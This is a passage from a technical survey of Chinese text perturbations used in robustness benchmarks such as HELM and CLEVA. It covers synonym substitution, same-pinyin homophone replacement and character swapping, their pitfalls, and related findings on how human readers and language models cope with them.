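Replacing 的 contradicts the documentation, according to which the program skips stopwords. 的 is the most common character in Chinese, and practically every stopword list includes it. TextAttack's list also contains 也, 例如 and 人, so a program using that list could have made only two of the six replacements. Stanford CRFM describes the English and Chinese synonym perturbations in the same words, including "excluding punctuations and stopwords". The most likely explanation is that the developers copied the English description without adding a filter to the Chinese program. The program may instead have a filter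 with an unusually short list. Either way, 的 can be replaced, and at a rate of 0.3, a passage with four 的 would lose at least one 76 percent of the time.

### Hard cases

Words with several senses cause trouble for any program that looks up a word without first working out which sense applies. *Chinese Synonyms* is a collection based partly on the extended Cilin, and its compiler warns that a dictionary alone cannot determine the right sense and suggests adding a statistical or machine-learning model. HowNet lists the senses separately, but the program still has to choose one. Ordinary word vectors combine all of a word's senses into one list of numbers. A masked model handles 想 ("want" or "miss") much better, because words for "miss" don't fit before "buy".

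Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe two remedies in *SemAttack*, with English examples. The first is to keep only the WordNet synonyms for a word's most frequent part of speech. This stops a program from replacing the verb "use" with "exploitation", but it wouldn't help with 想, which is a verb in all three senses. The second is to compute a separate vector for each occurrence of a word. They run up to 100 Wikipedia sentences per word through BERT, then find the nearest neighbours of the target word as it appears in the test sentence. For "experienced", this gives "encountered" in "what I've experienced here" and "skilled" in "experienced sales rep".

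Fixed phrases are harder because a word in one may not have its usual meaning. 打电话 ("make a phone call") is literally "hit phone". A thesaurus may list 击打 ("strike") for 打, which produces "strike the telephone", and HowNet and word vectors can lead to the same mistake. A masked model has learned which verbs go with 电话 but may choose 接 ("answer"), which turns the caller into the person receiving the call. Qiang and colleagues removed fixed expressions and proper names from their dataset because no other word could suitably replace them. The methods they compared would therefore probably score lower on unfiltered questions.

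Replacing words from a thesaurus leaves most names unchanged because they have no entry, but it can alter names that are also ordinary words. The phone brand 小米 (Xiaomi) means "millet", so a thesaurus could turn "a Xiaomi phone" into "a foxtail millet phone". Word vectors and masked models are more likely to suggest another brand, such as 华为 (Huawei). The new sentence reads naturally, but the answer to any question about the brand changes.

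TextAttack's tutorial shows how much a masked model's substitutions can change a text's meaning. It runs an adversarial search on 20 Chinese news headlines, 12 of which the target model classified correctly before any changes. The search changed the target model's answer on five of the 12, and in all five it had replaced or damaged a name. In one, "North Korea condemns South Korean front-line troops for anti-North slogans" became "China condemns Japanese front-line troops for slogans of aggression". The target model's answer switched from international news to mainland Chinese politics, which is a reasonable category for the new headline. Random selection from the same candidates would do less damage, but it could still alter names.

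Some words are near-synonyms in everyday speech but have different technical meanings. 速度 and 速率 both mean roughly "speed", but in physics 速度 is velocity, which includes direction, and 速率 is speed alone. A car that rounds a bend at constant 速率 has a changing 速度, so swapping the words reverses the answer to a question about whether the car is accelerating. All four sources could suggest this swap because the words have similar definitions, occur in similar texts and fit the same gaps in a sentence.

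The right substitute for a counting word depends on the noun. Both 条 and 只 can count dogs, but only 条 can count trousers, so a thesaurus that lists them together will sometimes produce an error. 部 is a further problem because it can also mean "department". Masked models usually produce a counting word that suits the noun, but they can change the quantity. In 两斤苹果 ("two jin of apples", which is one kilogram), the model may replace 斤 with 个 and produce "two apples". The new phrase is natural Chinese, but it no longer gives the weight needed to solve an arithmetic problem.

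Differences in register affect answers the least. Chinese has many words for dying, from the plain 死 to 逝世 ("pass away", for respected people) and 驾崩, which applies only to emperors. Substitution from a thesaurus or HowNet can easily replace 死 with 驾崩 in a sentence about a goldfish. Word vectors separate 死 and 驾崩 somewhat, because they occur in different kinds of text, and a masked model would rarely choose 驾崩 for a goldfish. A reader would find the sentence comic but would still understand that the fish was dead.

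### Effects on model accuracy

Few results isolate the effect of synonym substitution in Chinese on recent language models. *HellaSwag-Pro* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested commonsense reasoning in Chinese and English and found that variations in a question can trigger wrong answers. The variations are not limited to synonyms, so the finding doesn't show how much synonyms contribute.

One Chinese example from Wang and colleagues comes close to strict synonymy. In a headline about students abroad, they replaced 什么 ("what") with 甚么, an older spelling of the same word, and a BERT classifier changed its label from education to entertainment news. They treat the change as a typo and found it by adversarial search rather than random selection.

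The available figures for random substitution are for English and older classifiers. Dhole and colleagues applied 25 to 30 transformations that change words, including synonym replacement, to each of four tests. Scores fell by an average of 2 to 6 percent across the tests, compared with 12 to 31 percent for the one or two transformations per test that altered individual characters. Contributors labelled each transformation by whether it preserved meaning. On average, the 22 labelled as best preserving meaning lowered accuracy more than 20 labelled as possibly changing it. These labels were the contributors' own judgements, so some may be too generous, but the comparison is still a reason not to treat a small loss of accuracy as proof that the substitutes were good.

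## Replacing words with others of the same pinyin

Unlike synonym substitution, same-pinyin substitution keeps a word's sound and changes its meaning. When 手机 (shǒujī, "phone") becomes 收集 (shōují, "collect"), the reader has to work out the intended word from its sound and the rest of the sentence. The test is fair only if the reader can do this, which depends partly on what the program counts as the same pinyin.

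### Tone and unit

The program can ignore tone or require the tones to match, and it can replace whole words or single characters. The table shows the four combinations applied to 手机 in 我想买一部新手机 ("I want to buy a new phone").

| Unit | Tone | Output | Gloss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole word | Ignored | 我想买一部新收集 | I want to buy a new "collect" |
| Whole word | Must match | 我想买一部新手机 | Unchanged, because no common word sounds exactly like 手机 |
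| Character | Ignored | 我想买一部新手级 | I want to buy a new "hand grade" |
| Character | Must match | 我想买一部新手鸡 | I want to buy a new "hand chicken" |

The whole-word versions take substitutes from a word list, so they always produce real words. Replacing single characters usually creates a non-word such as 手鸡, which readers immediately recognise as a mistake and can correct by saying it aloud. ModelScope's *Source code for data_juicer.ops.mapper.nlpcda_zh_mapper*, a program that creates varied training text, replaces single characters with homophones. HELM and CLEVA replace whole words and ignore tone, as in the first row. This matches the way people type.

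"The same pinyin" is slightly ambiguous because people type pinyin without marks between syllables. For example, fangan can stand for 方案 (fāng'àn, "plan") or 反感 (fǎngǎn, "aversion"), which divide the letters differently. A program that compares words syllable by syllable would miss this pair.

### How the program picks a substitute

HELM's version is based on the Chinese "butter finger" program in NL-Augmenter, which uses three lists: 16,142 characters with their pinyin, the 3,500 most frequent characters, and 575,173 words combined from several sources. HELM's function has settings for the rate, for rare characters (0.05 by default), for tone (ignored by default) and for word-level replacement (on by default). Stanford CRFM does not explain these settings, but their names and NL-Augmenter's description suggest the following procedure.

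1. Segment the sentence and select words at random, as in the synonym procedure but with a probability of 0.05. Suppose this selects 手机.
2. Find the pinyin of the selected word and drop the tones, so that 手机 becomes shouji.
3. If the word has several characters, look for other words with the same toneless pinyin, such as 收集 or 首级 ("severed head").
4. If the word is a single character, look for other characters instead. Use the rare ones with a probability of 0.05 and the frequent ones otherwise.
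5. Pick one candidate at random and put it in the sentence.

At CLEVA's rate of 0.05, the program replaces an average of 0.35 of the seven words and leaves the sentence unchanged 70 percent of the time. A text needs at least 14 words before a change is more likely than not. A robustness score for short questions is therefore based largely on questions that this perturbation left unchanged.

When the program replaces a single-character word such as 买 (mǎi, "buy") under the default settings, it usually chooses a frequent character such as 卖 (mài, "sell"), 麦 (mài, "wheat") or 埋 (mái, "bury"). About one time in twenty it chooses a rare one such as 荬 (mǎi), which occurs in the name of a wild vegetable. If the tone has to match, no frequent character is available, so the program can only choose a rare one or leave 买 unchanged. Switching from words to characters raises the number of draws from seven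 to eight, so the sentence stays unchanged 66 percent of the time. It also lets the program replace each character of 手机 separately.

Without the rare-character setting, an even draw would mostly pick characters that few readers know, because almost four in five of the 16,142 characters are missing from the frequent list. NL-Augmenter's description mentions no similar preference for frequent words. If the program has none, it is as likely to replace 手机 with 首级 ("severed head") as with 收集, although an input method would normally list 首级 much lower.

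### Wrong readings of polyphones

The program can find words with the same pinyin only if it has the correct pinyin for the original. In 我要去银行 ("I want to go to the bank"), an example from the language-learning company Dragon Mandarin, a character-by-character converter misreads 行, which has more than one pronunciation, and gives yín xíng instead of yínháng.

In a robustness test, a wrong reading produces the wrong candidates. If the program reads 银行 (yínháng, "bank") as yinxing, it might substitute 银杏 (yínxìng, "ginkgo") and produce "I want to go to the ginkgo". Nobody who typed yinhang would get this word, and a reader couldn't recover "bank" by sounding it out. The correct reading could give 引航 (yǐnháng, "piloting a ship"), which makes no more sense in the sentence but does sound like the original.

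Looking up whole words prevents this mistake, except when the polyphone is a word by itself. In 他长高了 ("he has grown taller"), 长 is pronounced zhǎng and means "grow", but the character can also be read cháng, "long". A program that reads it as cháng might replace it with 唱 (chàng, "sing"). To avoid this, the program would need to choose the pronunciation from the whole sentence or skip single-character polyphones. Skipping them would exclude some very common words, including 还 (hái, "still", or huán, "return").

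### Substitutes that make sense

Most same-pinyin substitutions produce a visible mistake. A few produce a normal sentence with a different meaning, which gives neither a person nor a model any sign of a typo.

| Original | Altered text | Tones |
|---|---|---|
| 我想买一部新手机 ("I want to buy a new phone") | 我想卖一部新手机 ("I want to sell a new phone") | Differ |
| 山西的省会 ("the capital of Shanxi") | 陕西的省会 ("the capital of Shaanxi") | Differ |
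| 一元 ("one yuan") | 亿元 ("a hundred million yuan") | Differ |
| 我没去 ("I didn't go") | 我妹去 ("my sister is going") | Differ |
| 这种药能治癌 ("this drug can treat cancer") | 这种药能致癌 ("this drug can cause cancer") | Match |

Shanxi and Shaanxi are neighbouring provinces whose names differ only in the tone of the first syllable (English adds the second "a" to tell them apart). If a question asks for the capital of Shanxi, the answer is Taiyuan. Substituting Shaanxi changes the correct answer to Xi'an, but a model that gives it is marked wrong. Requiring the same tone would prevent the first four changes in the table but not the last, because 治 ("treat") and 致 ("cause") are both zhì.

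The fourth example also loses its negation. Replacing 不 (bù, "not") is less risky because its common homophones include 步 (bù, "step") and 布 (bù, "cloth"), and 我步去 ("I step go") is plainly a typo for "I'm not going". But a model that overlooks the odd character could still give the opposite answer. Substitution can also add a negation, since the counting word 部 in the phone sentence is an exact homophone of 不.

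Names cause another problem because the program makes a separate random draw for each occurrence of a word. 小明 (Xiǎomíng), the usual name for a child in Chinese arithmetic problems, is pronounced the same as 小名 ("nickname"). If the program changes the name in the problem but not in the question, most readers will still connect the two. With less familiar names, they may not. 张 and 章 are both surnames pronounced Zhāng, so replacing one with the other can introduce a new person.

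### Words without a partner

Some words have no substitute. No other frequent character has the toneless pinyin of 您 (nín, the polite "you"), and longer words are much less likely than short ones to share their pinyin with another word. About 400 toneless syllables give 160,000 two-syllable combinations but 64 million three-syllable ones. Two three-syllable words will therefore rarely have the same pinyin by chance, and a word such as 图书馆 (túshūguǎn, "library") will normally be left unchanged.

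If the program leaves such words unchanged, the actual rate falls below 0.05. Technical terms and full names are more likely to be left unchanged, because many of them are long. A passage about 光合作用 ("photosynthesis") may have typos in its everyday words but none in its most important term. An evaluator therefore probably learns more about errors in short, common words than about errors in specialist vocabulary.

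### Recovering the intended word

In 我想买一部新收集, the context narrows the choice to things such as 手机 ("phone") and 相机 (xiàngjī, "camera"), and the sound then identifies 手机. A model that used context alone might guess the wrong device. Context alone would still be enough for some questions. If the answer options are "buy something" and "sell something", the model doesn't need to identify the phone.

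The kind of substitution also affects the tokens that a model receives. Unlike 收集, the non-word 手鸡 is unlikely to have a single token, so the model would probably receive separate tokens for "hand" and "chicken". Substituting individual characters instead of whole words can therefore change the difficulty of the test even when the number of typos stays the same, and the split word may help the model detect the typo.

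Phun-Bench, the June 2026 benchmark of Chinese sounds, tests how well models recover words by sound alone. For example, a model is given the nonsense string 仁截帝聆 and has to name the common idiom with the same pronunciation, 人杰地灵 (rénjié dìlíng, roughly "a remarkable place that produces remarkable people"). Yue and colleagues also tested two steps of the task separately, converting the string to pinyin and naming the idiom from its pinyin. The last column below multiplies the two success rates to estimate how often a model would succeed if it took both steps.

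| Model | Idiom directly | String to pinyin | Pinyin to idiom | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15% | 96% | 83% | 79% |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 56% | 97% | 90% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 100% | 95% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without reasoning, the models can give the pronunciations but seldom use them unprompted. Yue and colleagues suggest that models don't associate homophones directly and need to go through the pinyin. The reasoning traces support this, as the models often write out the pinyin before they name the idiom. DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, was already almost perfect, so recovering sounds is unlikely to be a serious obstacle for current reasoning models when the task clearly calls for it.

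A second task gives the models more context. Each of its 1,684 sentences contains a pun, and the model has to find the punning word and name the word it stands for. Finding the punning word was evidently easier than naming the intended one. GPT-4o found the punning word in 98 percent of the sentences but recovered the intended word in only 71 percent, and Qwen3-8B scored 96 and 35 percent. DeepSeek-R1 recovered the intended word in 81 percent, while native-speaking students got nearly everything right in a small sample.

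Neither task closely resembles a CLEVA question. The idiom task is harder than an occasional typo because it replaces all four characters and removes the context. But in that task the model is told to look for a homophone. A model answering a perturbed question gets no such hint and may assume 收集 is the intended word.

### What models know about tone

PinyinBench, a benchmark from November 2026, tests tone separately from the rest of the syllable. In *Phonological Knowledge of Chinese Characters in Language Models*, Ji, Hu and Hu (2026) built 38,183 pairs of sentences about how characters sound. In the main task, one sentence correctly states that two characters have the same pronunciation, including tone, and the other wrongly states this about two characters whose pronunciations differ. For 包 (bāo), the correct sentence might name 胞 (bāo). The wrong one might name 刀 (dāo), which has a different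 initial consonant, or 抱 (bào), which differs only in tone. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| What differs | Example for 包 (bāo) | Qwen2.5 base models | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 地 (dì) | 56.3–78.7% | 88.2% | 98.4% |
| Opening consonant | 刀 (dāo) | 53.6–67.7% | 81.7% | 92.3% |
| Vowel part | 悲 (bēi) | 53.9–69.1% | 80.0% | 90.7% |
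| Tone | 抱 (bào) | 51.1–55.7% | 59.0% | 72.7% |

The base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, barely beat guessing on tone at any size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, whose training included audio, does only a little better. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is much newer and larger but gets more than a quarter of the tone contrasts wrong. The comparison is rough because the scoring differs: Ji and colleagues checked which sentence each base model assigned the higher probability, whereas the other two models chose between two options.

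Qwen2.5-7B stores a character's tone but makes little use of it, so the weakness is apparently not a simple lack of information. Ji and colleagues trained small classifiers to read a character's pronunciation from the numbers that the model stores for it, and the classifiers could identify the tone well even from the first layer. But when the researchers altered those numbers to push the model towards characters with another tone, the output moved much less than when they did the same for consonants or vowels. On their measure of the effect, tone scored 0.16, against 0.52 for opening consonants and 0.40 for vowel parts.

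DeepSeek-V4-Flash's low tone score may not matter much for toneless substitution. To get from 收集 to 手机, a model has to match the consonants and vowels and ignore the tones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is good at matching consonants and vowels, and poor tone judgement doesn't prevent it from ignoring tones. A model also doesn't need tone to tell 买 from 卖 or Shanxi from Shaanxi in writing, because the characters differ and it has learned what each of them means. The low tone score is therefore no reason to expect a large drop on CLEVA's perturbation. It also doesn't show that whole-word substitutes with matching tones would be easier for a model, though they probably are for people.

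PinyinBench measures explicit judgements about isolated characters, which is a different skill from answering a question with a typo in it. Ji and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash without extended reasoning, which could make a considerable difference because a model that writes bāo and bào next to each other can compare the tone marks. In Phun-Bench, reasoning models matched or beat the students at picking a word that differed from another only in tone, such as 机要 (jīyào, "confidential") for 纪要 (jìyào, "minutes of a meeting").

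Language models still have difficulty with polyphones. One PinyinBench task asks which character sounds like 长 in 生长 (shēngzhǎng, "grow"). DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose correctly 86 percent of the time when the wrong option matched no pronunciation of 长, but 59 percent of the time when it was 常 (cháng), which matches the character's other pronunciation. For the largest Qwen2.5 model, accuracy fell from 96 to 50 percent. An evaluator who uses such a model to supply pinyin for a substitution program could therefore get some of the same errors as with a character-by-character lookup, at least if the model answers without reasoning. However, the task does not ask for pinyin directly, and a model that fails it might still write the correct pinyin for 生长.

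### Giving homophones the same tokens

Another approach is to build a model that can't distinguish between homophones. In *Sub-Character Tokenization for Chinese Pretrained Language Models*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2021) replaced each character with a code before dividing the text into tokens. Their pinyin code consists of the syllable, its tone and a number that separates characters with the same pronunciation. A program then merges frequent sequences of these codes into a vocabulary of 22,675 tokens, which can represent parts of characters, whole characters or several characters.

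A variant of the method leaves out the number, so homophones such as 意义 ("meaning") and 异议 ("objection"), both yìyì, produce exactly the same tokens. Si and colleagues trained small BERT-type models on an online encyclopedia, then replaced a share of the characters in three tests with random homophones. The tests involve sorting news headlines by topic, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and answering multiple-choice questions about a text.

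| Test | Tokens | No typos | 7.5% typos | 15% typos | 37.5% typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | Characters | 64.1 | 63.1 | 59.0 | 25.2 |
| Headlines | Pinyin without numbers | 63.3 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 63.3 |
| Inference | Characters | 68.4 | 64.9 | 56.9 | 36.4 |
| Inference | Pinyin without numbers | 67.9 | 67.9 | 67.9 | 67.9 |
| Reading | Characters | 53.1 | 51.5 | 49.2 | 44.0 |
| Reading | Pinyin without numbers | 53.7 | 53.7 | 53.7 | 53.7 |

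The scores are constant because the model receives the same input with and without typos. The experiment therefore measures how much the score drops when the model can't distinguish homophones. On clean text, the drop was less than one point on two tests, and there was none on the third. Pinyin alone did not help, since the version with the numbers scored 27.5 on headlines at the highest typo rate, hardly better than the model that used characters, and did worse than that model at most of the lower rates.

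The character-based model lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points at a typo rate of 7.5 percent, the rate closest to CLEVA's 5 percent of words. The steep losses came when about a third of the characters were wrong. These models are small and old, and the typos replaced single characters with exact homophones, so the figures are only a rough guide to how CLEVA's perturbation would affect current models.

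Si and colleagues motivate the method with a picture of an input method listing candidates for "yi yi", but some of those candidates have different tones, such as 疑义 (yíyì, "doubtful point"). Since the code includes the tone, 疑义 and 意义 get different tokens, and so do 收集 and 手机. The model would be unaffected by the homophones in the experiment but not by CLEVA's toneless substitutions. Dropping the tone as well would fix this, but it would also give 买 ("buy") and 卖 ("sell") the same code.

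Speech recognition makes a wider range of errors. When people with different accents read questions aloud and commercial software transcribed them, about 30 percent of the characters were wrong. On pairs of questions with the same meaning, the character-based model fell from 73.0 to 44.1 percent, and the pinyin version with the numbers from 73.2 to 45.2. In *Exploring the Usage of Chinese Pinyin in Pretraining*, Wang, Xu and Shang (2023) tried various ways of adding pinyin to a model's training to address the same problem, which they describe as errors from words with "the same or similar pronunciation".

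Merging homophones is less attractive for a chatbot than for a classifier. A classifier only has to output a label, but a chatbot has to write characters, and a token that stands for both 意义 and 异议 doesn't determine which to write. The chatbot would also have to rely on the surrounding text to tell a drug that treats cancer (治癌) from one that causes it (致癌).

### Choosing homophones by self-information

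Random selection gives every word with the right pinyin the same chance of being chosen. Qian, Orăsan and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Generating Chinese Homophone Words to Probe Machine Translation Estimation Systems*, instead used a language model to choose among them. They were studying social media slang in which people deliberately replace a word with one that sounds similar. For example, 劳资 (láozī), literally "labour and capital", is a common way to write 老子 (lǎozi), an arrogant word for "I". Such slang often causes translation errors, and Qian and colleagues wanted to know whether programs that estimate translation quality work on new examples of it.

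The method starts like the NL-Augmenter program. It converts a slang word to toneless pinyin, finds all the characters for each syllable, combines them and removes infrequent combinations. For five slang words, this left 172 candidates. The method then calculates the self-information of each candidate:

I(x) = −log₂ P(x)

Here P(x) is the probability that a language model assigns to the candidate x. Less expected words have higher self-information. A candidate with a probability of 1 in 8 has 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has 10 bits. Qian and colleagues applied the frequency filter first because they assumed that good slang should be distinctive without being too uncommon.

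Two regular Weibo users rated how well each candidate could replace the original slang. Self-information from Qwen1.5-7B had a rank correlation of 0.26 with their average rating when they saw the whole post, and 0.33 when they saw only the words. For an older method based on character frequency, the correlations were −0.09 and 0.15. The two raters agreed with each other much more, at about 0.64. Self-information therefore predicts people's ratings better than character frequency does, but still only weakly. The top-rated candidate was usually just the standard spelling that the slang was meant to disguise. This was the case for 劳资, where 老子 was rated highest, and for at least three of the other four words.

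Qian and colleagues then put the five best candidates for each slang word into 167 posts and left the translations unchanged. A stable program should rate the translations about as well as before. For Mixtral 8x7B, a general language model, the correlation with human quality scores fell from 0.19 to between 0.05 and 0.12. DeepSeek-67B's fell from 0.21 to between 0.09 and 0.20. The correlation for a smaller model trained specifically for the task stayed between 0.18 and 0.20. With so few posts and such low initial correlations, some of these changes could be due to chance.

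A program that ignored the slang entirely would be perfectly stable, so a second experiment replaced the machine translations with human ones to see whether the scores rose. The small model's scores rose in 67 percent of cases, and those from a version of DeepSeek-67B with extra training rose in 90 percent. Qian and colleagues conclude that the larger language models offer the best balance.

A program for same-pinyin typos could use self-information in the same way, but it matters whether the program chooses candidates with high or low values. In 我想买一部新手机, a language model that sees the whole sentence will assign 卖 ("sell") a far higher probability than 麦 ("wheat") as a replacement for 买. Choosing the candidate with the lowest self-information would therefore produce fluent sentences but often change the correct answer. Choosing one with higher self-information makes the typo obvious, so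 the model being tested is more likely to detect it.

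## Swapping characters

Character swapping is the easiest of CLEVA's three perturbations to program because it needs no synonym dictionary or pronunciation table. The term "character swap" can mean exchanging either two neighbouring characters or any two characters in the text.

### Neighbouring characters or any two

Most tools swap neighbouring characters. NL-Augmenter's Chinese swap works this way, as does the English letter swap that Zhu and colleagues tested. *CHAOS* (2025), a test of how well models read charts, swaps neighbouring characters within words. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) swaps neighbouring characters in one perturbation and neighbouring words in another. The exception is CLEVA, which, according to Li and colleagues, "randomly swaps any two Chinese characters with a probability of 0.05".

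They don't explain what the probability applies to, and the possible readings differ widely. The table compares them for an eight-character sentence, such as 我想买一部新手机 ("I want to buy a new phone"), and for a 100-character question.

| Operation | What has a 0.05 chance | Average swaps, 8 characters | Chance of no swap, 8 characters | Average swaps, 100 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | Each neighbouring pair | 0.35 | 70% | 5 |
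| Neighbours within a word | Each word of two or more characters | 0.05 | 95% | 1.5, if it has 30 such words |
| Any two | Each character, with a random partner | 0.4 | 66% | 5 |
| Any two | Each possible pair | 1.4 | 24% | 248 |
| Any two | The text as a whole | 0.05 | 95% | 0.05 |

Applying the swap probability to every possible pair of characters would make a long question unintelligible, so CLEVA's developers almost certainly didn't mean that. Applying it once per character most closely matches the other two perturbations, which make one random draw per word. This moves about one character in ten, because each swap moves two characters.

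The two operations also differ in how far they move characters. Two characters picked at random from the eight-character sentence are neighbours a quarter of the time. In a 100-character question, they are neighbours 2 percent of the time, and the average distance between them is 34 characters. A reader who finds an odd character then has to look several lines away for the one that belongs there.

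### Four swaps and what they do to the meaning

| Swap | Clean text | Altered text | Meaning of the altered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a word, giving a non-word | 我在学习中文 ("I am studying Chinese") | 我在习学中文 | "I am *dystuing* Chinese" |
| Within a word, giving another word | 我想买牛奶 ("I want to buy milk") | 我想买奶牛 | "I want to buy a dairy cow" |
| Across a word boundary | 公司资金雄厚 ("the company has ample funds") | 公司资雄金厚 | Roughly "the company fu-am-nds-ple" |
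| Between distant words | 我爱你 ("I love you") | 你爱我 | "You love me" |

The first swap does little harm. 习学 is not a standard modern word, so a reader notices the mistake, and both characters relate to learning. The second swap produces a normal sentence about a different purchase, with no sign of an error.

Chinese has many words that form another word when reversed, such as 牛奶 ("milk") and 奶牛 ("dairy cow"), 蜜蜂 ("bee") and 蜂蜜 ("honey"), 领带 ("tie") and 带领 ("lead"), and 故事 ("story") and 事故 ("accident"). Ma, Li and Dong (2024), in *Native and Non-Native Speakers’ Recognition of Chinese Two-Character Words*, report that swapping the characters of a two-character word gives a non-word 96.7 percent of the time, and that about 800 common words give another word. Roughly one swap in thirty may therefore produce a real word, though the share in running text could be higher or lower. Some of these swaps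 are harmless, such as 相互 to 互相, which both mean "mutually", but swapping the characters of a number can change its value, as when 十三 ("thirteen") becomes 三十 ("thirty").

The third swap damages two words at once, 资金 ("funds") and 雄厚 ("ample"). Swaps across a word boundary can also produce normal Chinese when both words are single characters. For example, swapping the first two characters of 很不好 ("very bad") gives 不很好 ("not very good").

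In the fourth example, the subject and the object change places. Chinese nouns and pronouns have no endings to show who does what, so word order has to show it. *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization* (2025) lists Chinese, English and Vietnamese among the languages that require a strict word order, unlike Japanese and Latin.

Such reversals are a small share of all possible swaps, but they are easy to find in arithmetic problems. 小明有三个苹果,小红有五个 ("Xiao Ming has three apples, Xiao Hong has five") has 12 characters, so there are 66 possible swaps. Three exchange identical characters and change nothing. Two produce a fluent sentence with different facts, by exchanging either the numbers or the second characters of the names. If the question is how many apples Xiao Ming has, and the program leaves it unchanged, both swaps change the answer from three to five. Most of the others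 visibly damage the sentence, but they can damage the number too. Exchanging 三 ("three") with 红 ("red") gives 小明有红个苹果,小三有五个, which removes the number of Xiao Ming's apples and changes Xiao Hong's name to Xiao San.

### Swapped characters and human readers

People recognise a Chinese word faster after glimpsing its characters in the wrong order than after glimpsing unrelated characters. Psychologists call this the transposed-character effect. *Character Order Processing in Chinese Reading* (Gu, Li and Liversedge, 2015) found it both for isolated words and in sentences. In *The Effect of Transposed-Character Distance in Chinese Reading* (Gu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), people recognised isolated words such as 嘲讽 ("taunt") 126 milliseconds faster after briefly seeing the jumbled form, 讽嘲, than after seeing unrelated characters. They were faster still after seeing the word in its correct order,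 so readers do register the order.

Gu, Zhou and colleagues then tested sentences that stay jumbled while people read them, which are closer to a perturbed question. An eye tracker recorded how long students looked at the altered word. In the first experiment, 40 students read 64 sentences with three-character words such as 燕尾服 ("tuxedo"). In the second, 50 students read 80 sentences with four-character set phrases such as 目不转睛 ("with fixed gaze").

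| Characters exchanged | Time on three-character words (ms) | Time on four-character words (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 637 | 689 |
| Last two | 836 | 757 |
| First two | 910 | 866 |
| Second and fourth | – | 849 |
| First and third | 1,120 | 925 |

Swapping adjacent characters increased reading time by 10 to 43 percent, and swapping characters that had one other character between them increased it by 23 to 76 percent. Swaps that moved the first character slowed reading more than swaps at the end. One explanation from Gu, Zhou and colleagues is that the first character narrows down the possible words the most.

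The students answered 95 and 94 percent of comprehension questions correctly, but these figures include unaltered sentences, so they could hide some difficulty with the jumbled ones. A check on the first experiment's materials gives better evidence. Eight other people read the jumbled sentences, and all of them could name the original words. However, the researchers altered only one word per sentence and chose words whose characters form no other word when swapped, which excludes words like 牛奶.

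Swaps across a word boundary are harder to undo. Gu and Shi (2020), in *Cognitive Mechanisms of Chinese Character Position Processing and Word Boundary Effects*, describe a 2015 experiment in which readers saw a jumbled phrase just ahead of where they were looking. The correct phrase replaced it as soon as their eyes arrived. Swapping the middle characters of a single idiom, 捷足先登 ("the swift-footed arrive first"), caused no measurable delay. Swapping the middle characters of 资金雄厚, which is two words, slowed readers as much as replacing those characters with unrelated ones. The experiment measured only how much the preview helped, so it doesn't prove that people fail to understand 资雄金厚 when they read it directly.

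Readers overlook a swap more easily when both words stay whole. Liu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Transposed-Word Effect in Chinese Reading*, asked people to judge quickly whether sentences were grammatical. People tend to miss the exchange of two neighbouring words in this task, and Gu, Zhou and colleagues describe the effect in Chinese as robust for words of one to three characters. A swap like 我买想 in place of 我想买 ("I want to buy") may therefore be easier to read than one that breaks up two longer words.

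Reversible words activate both meanings at first. *The Character Position Encoding of Parafoveal Semantic Previews Is Flexible* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which 60 students were shown either 领带 ("tie") or 带领 ("lead") just before 西装 ("suit") appeared in the same place. Both helped them recognise "suit" about equally. A second experiment gave a similar result with 衫衬, a non-word made by swapping the characters of 衬衫 ("shirt"). The effect of the swapped order is brief. In an older experiment that Ma and colleagues describe, both orders of 领带 helped equally when "suit" followed after 157 milliseconds, but only the correct order helped after 314. Someone who reads "I want to buy a dairy cow (奶牛)" at leisure will therefore think of a cow, not milk (牛奶).

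### Swapped characters and language models

*Local Structure Matters Most in Most Languages* (Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2022) tested three small multilingual models on scrambled text in more than 120 languages. One of its methods, neighbour flipping, goes through the text and swaps characters with their neighbours at a set rate, so a character that is swapped repeatedly can move several places. Scores on eight tasks depended mainly on how much local disorder a text contained, and much less on how far its characters had moved overall.

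Languages written in Chinese characters held up better than most. Under neighbour flipping, their average score fell from 0.18 to 0.08, while the average for languages in Latin script fell to 0.03. Clouâtre and colleagues think this is most likely because a Chinese character carries meaning by itself. Swapping characters can turn English "water" into "rtawe", but it leaves 水 ("water") intact.

Tokenization is another possible explanation. Letter swaps break English words into fragments, whereas the models in this study gave almost every Chinese character its own token, so swaps leave the tokens intact. Clouâtre and colleagues doubt that tokenization explains the general pattern across languages, because the pattern also held for a model that reads characters directly. Tokenization still matters for newer models, many of which have single tokens for common words such as 学习, because swapping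 the characters in such a word can break up its token as well as change their order.

Breaking up the tokens alone lowers accuracy only slightly. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested Qwen-2.5-7B on Chinese questions split into single characters but left in the right order. The model's accuracy fell from 77.8 to 74.2 percent on a general knowledge test and from 78.8 to 76.8 percent on school mathematics. If swapping characters lowers such a model's accuracy much more than this, the changed order is probably the main cause.

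PAWS-X, one of the eight tasks in the 2022 study, was an exception to the general pattern. Reordering words lowered the models' performance on it even when most of the local order survived. In this task, models judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, and the paired sentences share most of their words but often arrange them differently. CLEVA also includes a task on whether two sentences have the same meaning, and swapping characters in one of them can change whether they do.

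Few recent tests use scrambled Chinese. The most direct is OrderProbe, from *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2026). Models must restore four-character expressions from every possible wrong order and briefly explain their meaning. On average, the twelve models restored 25 percent of the expressions in simplified Chinese but only 6 percent of those in Korean, whose letters represent sounds. This fits the idea that meaningful characters help, although the models may also have learned the Korean expressions less well.

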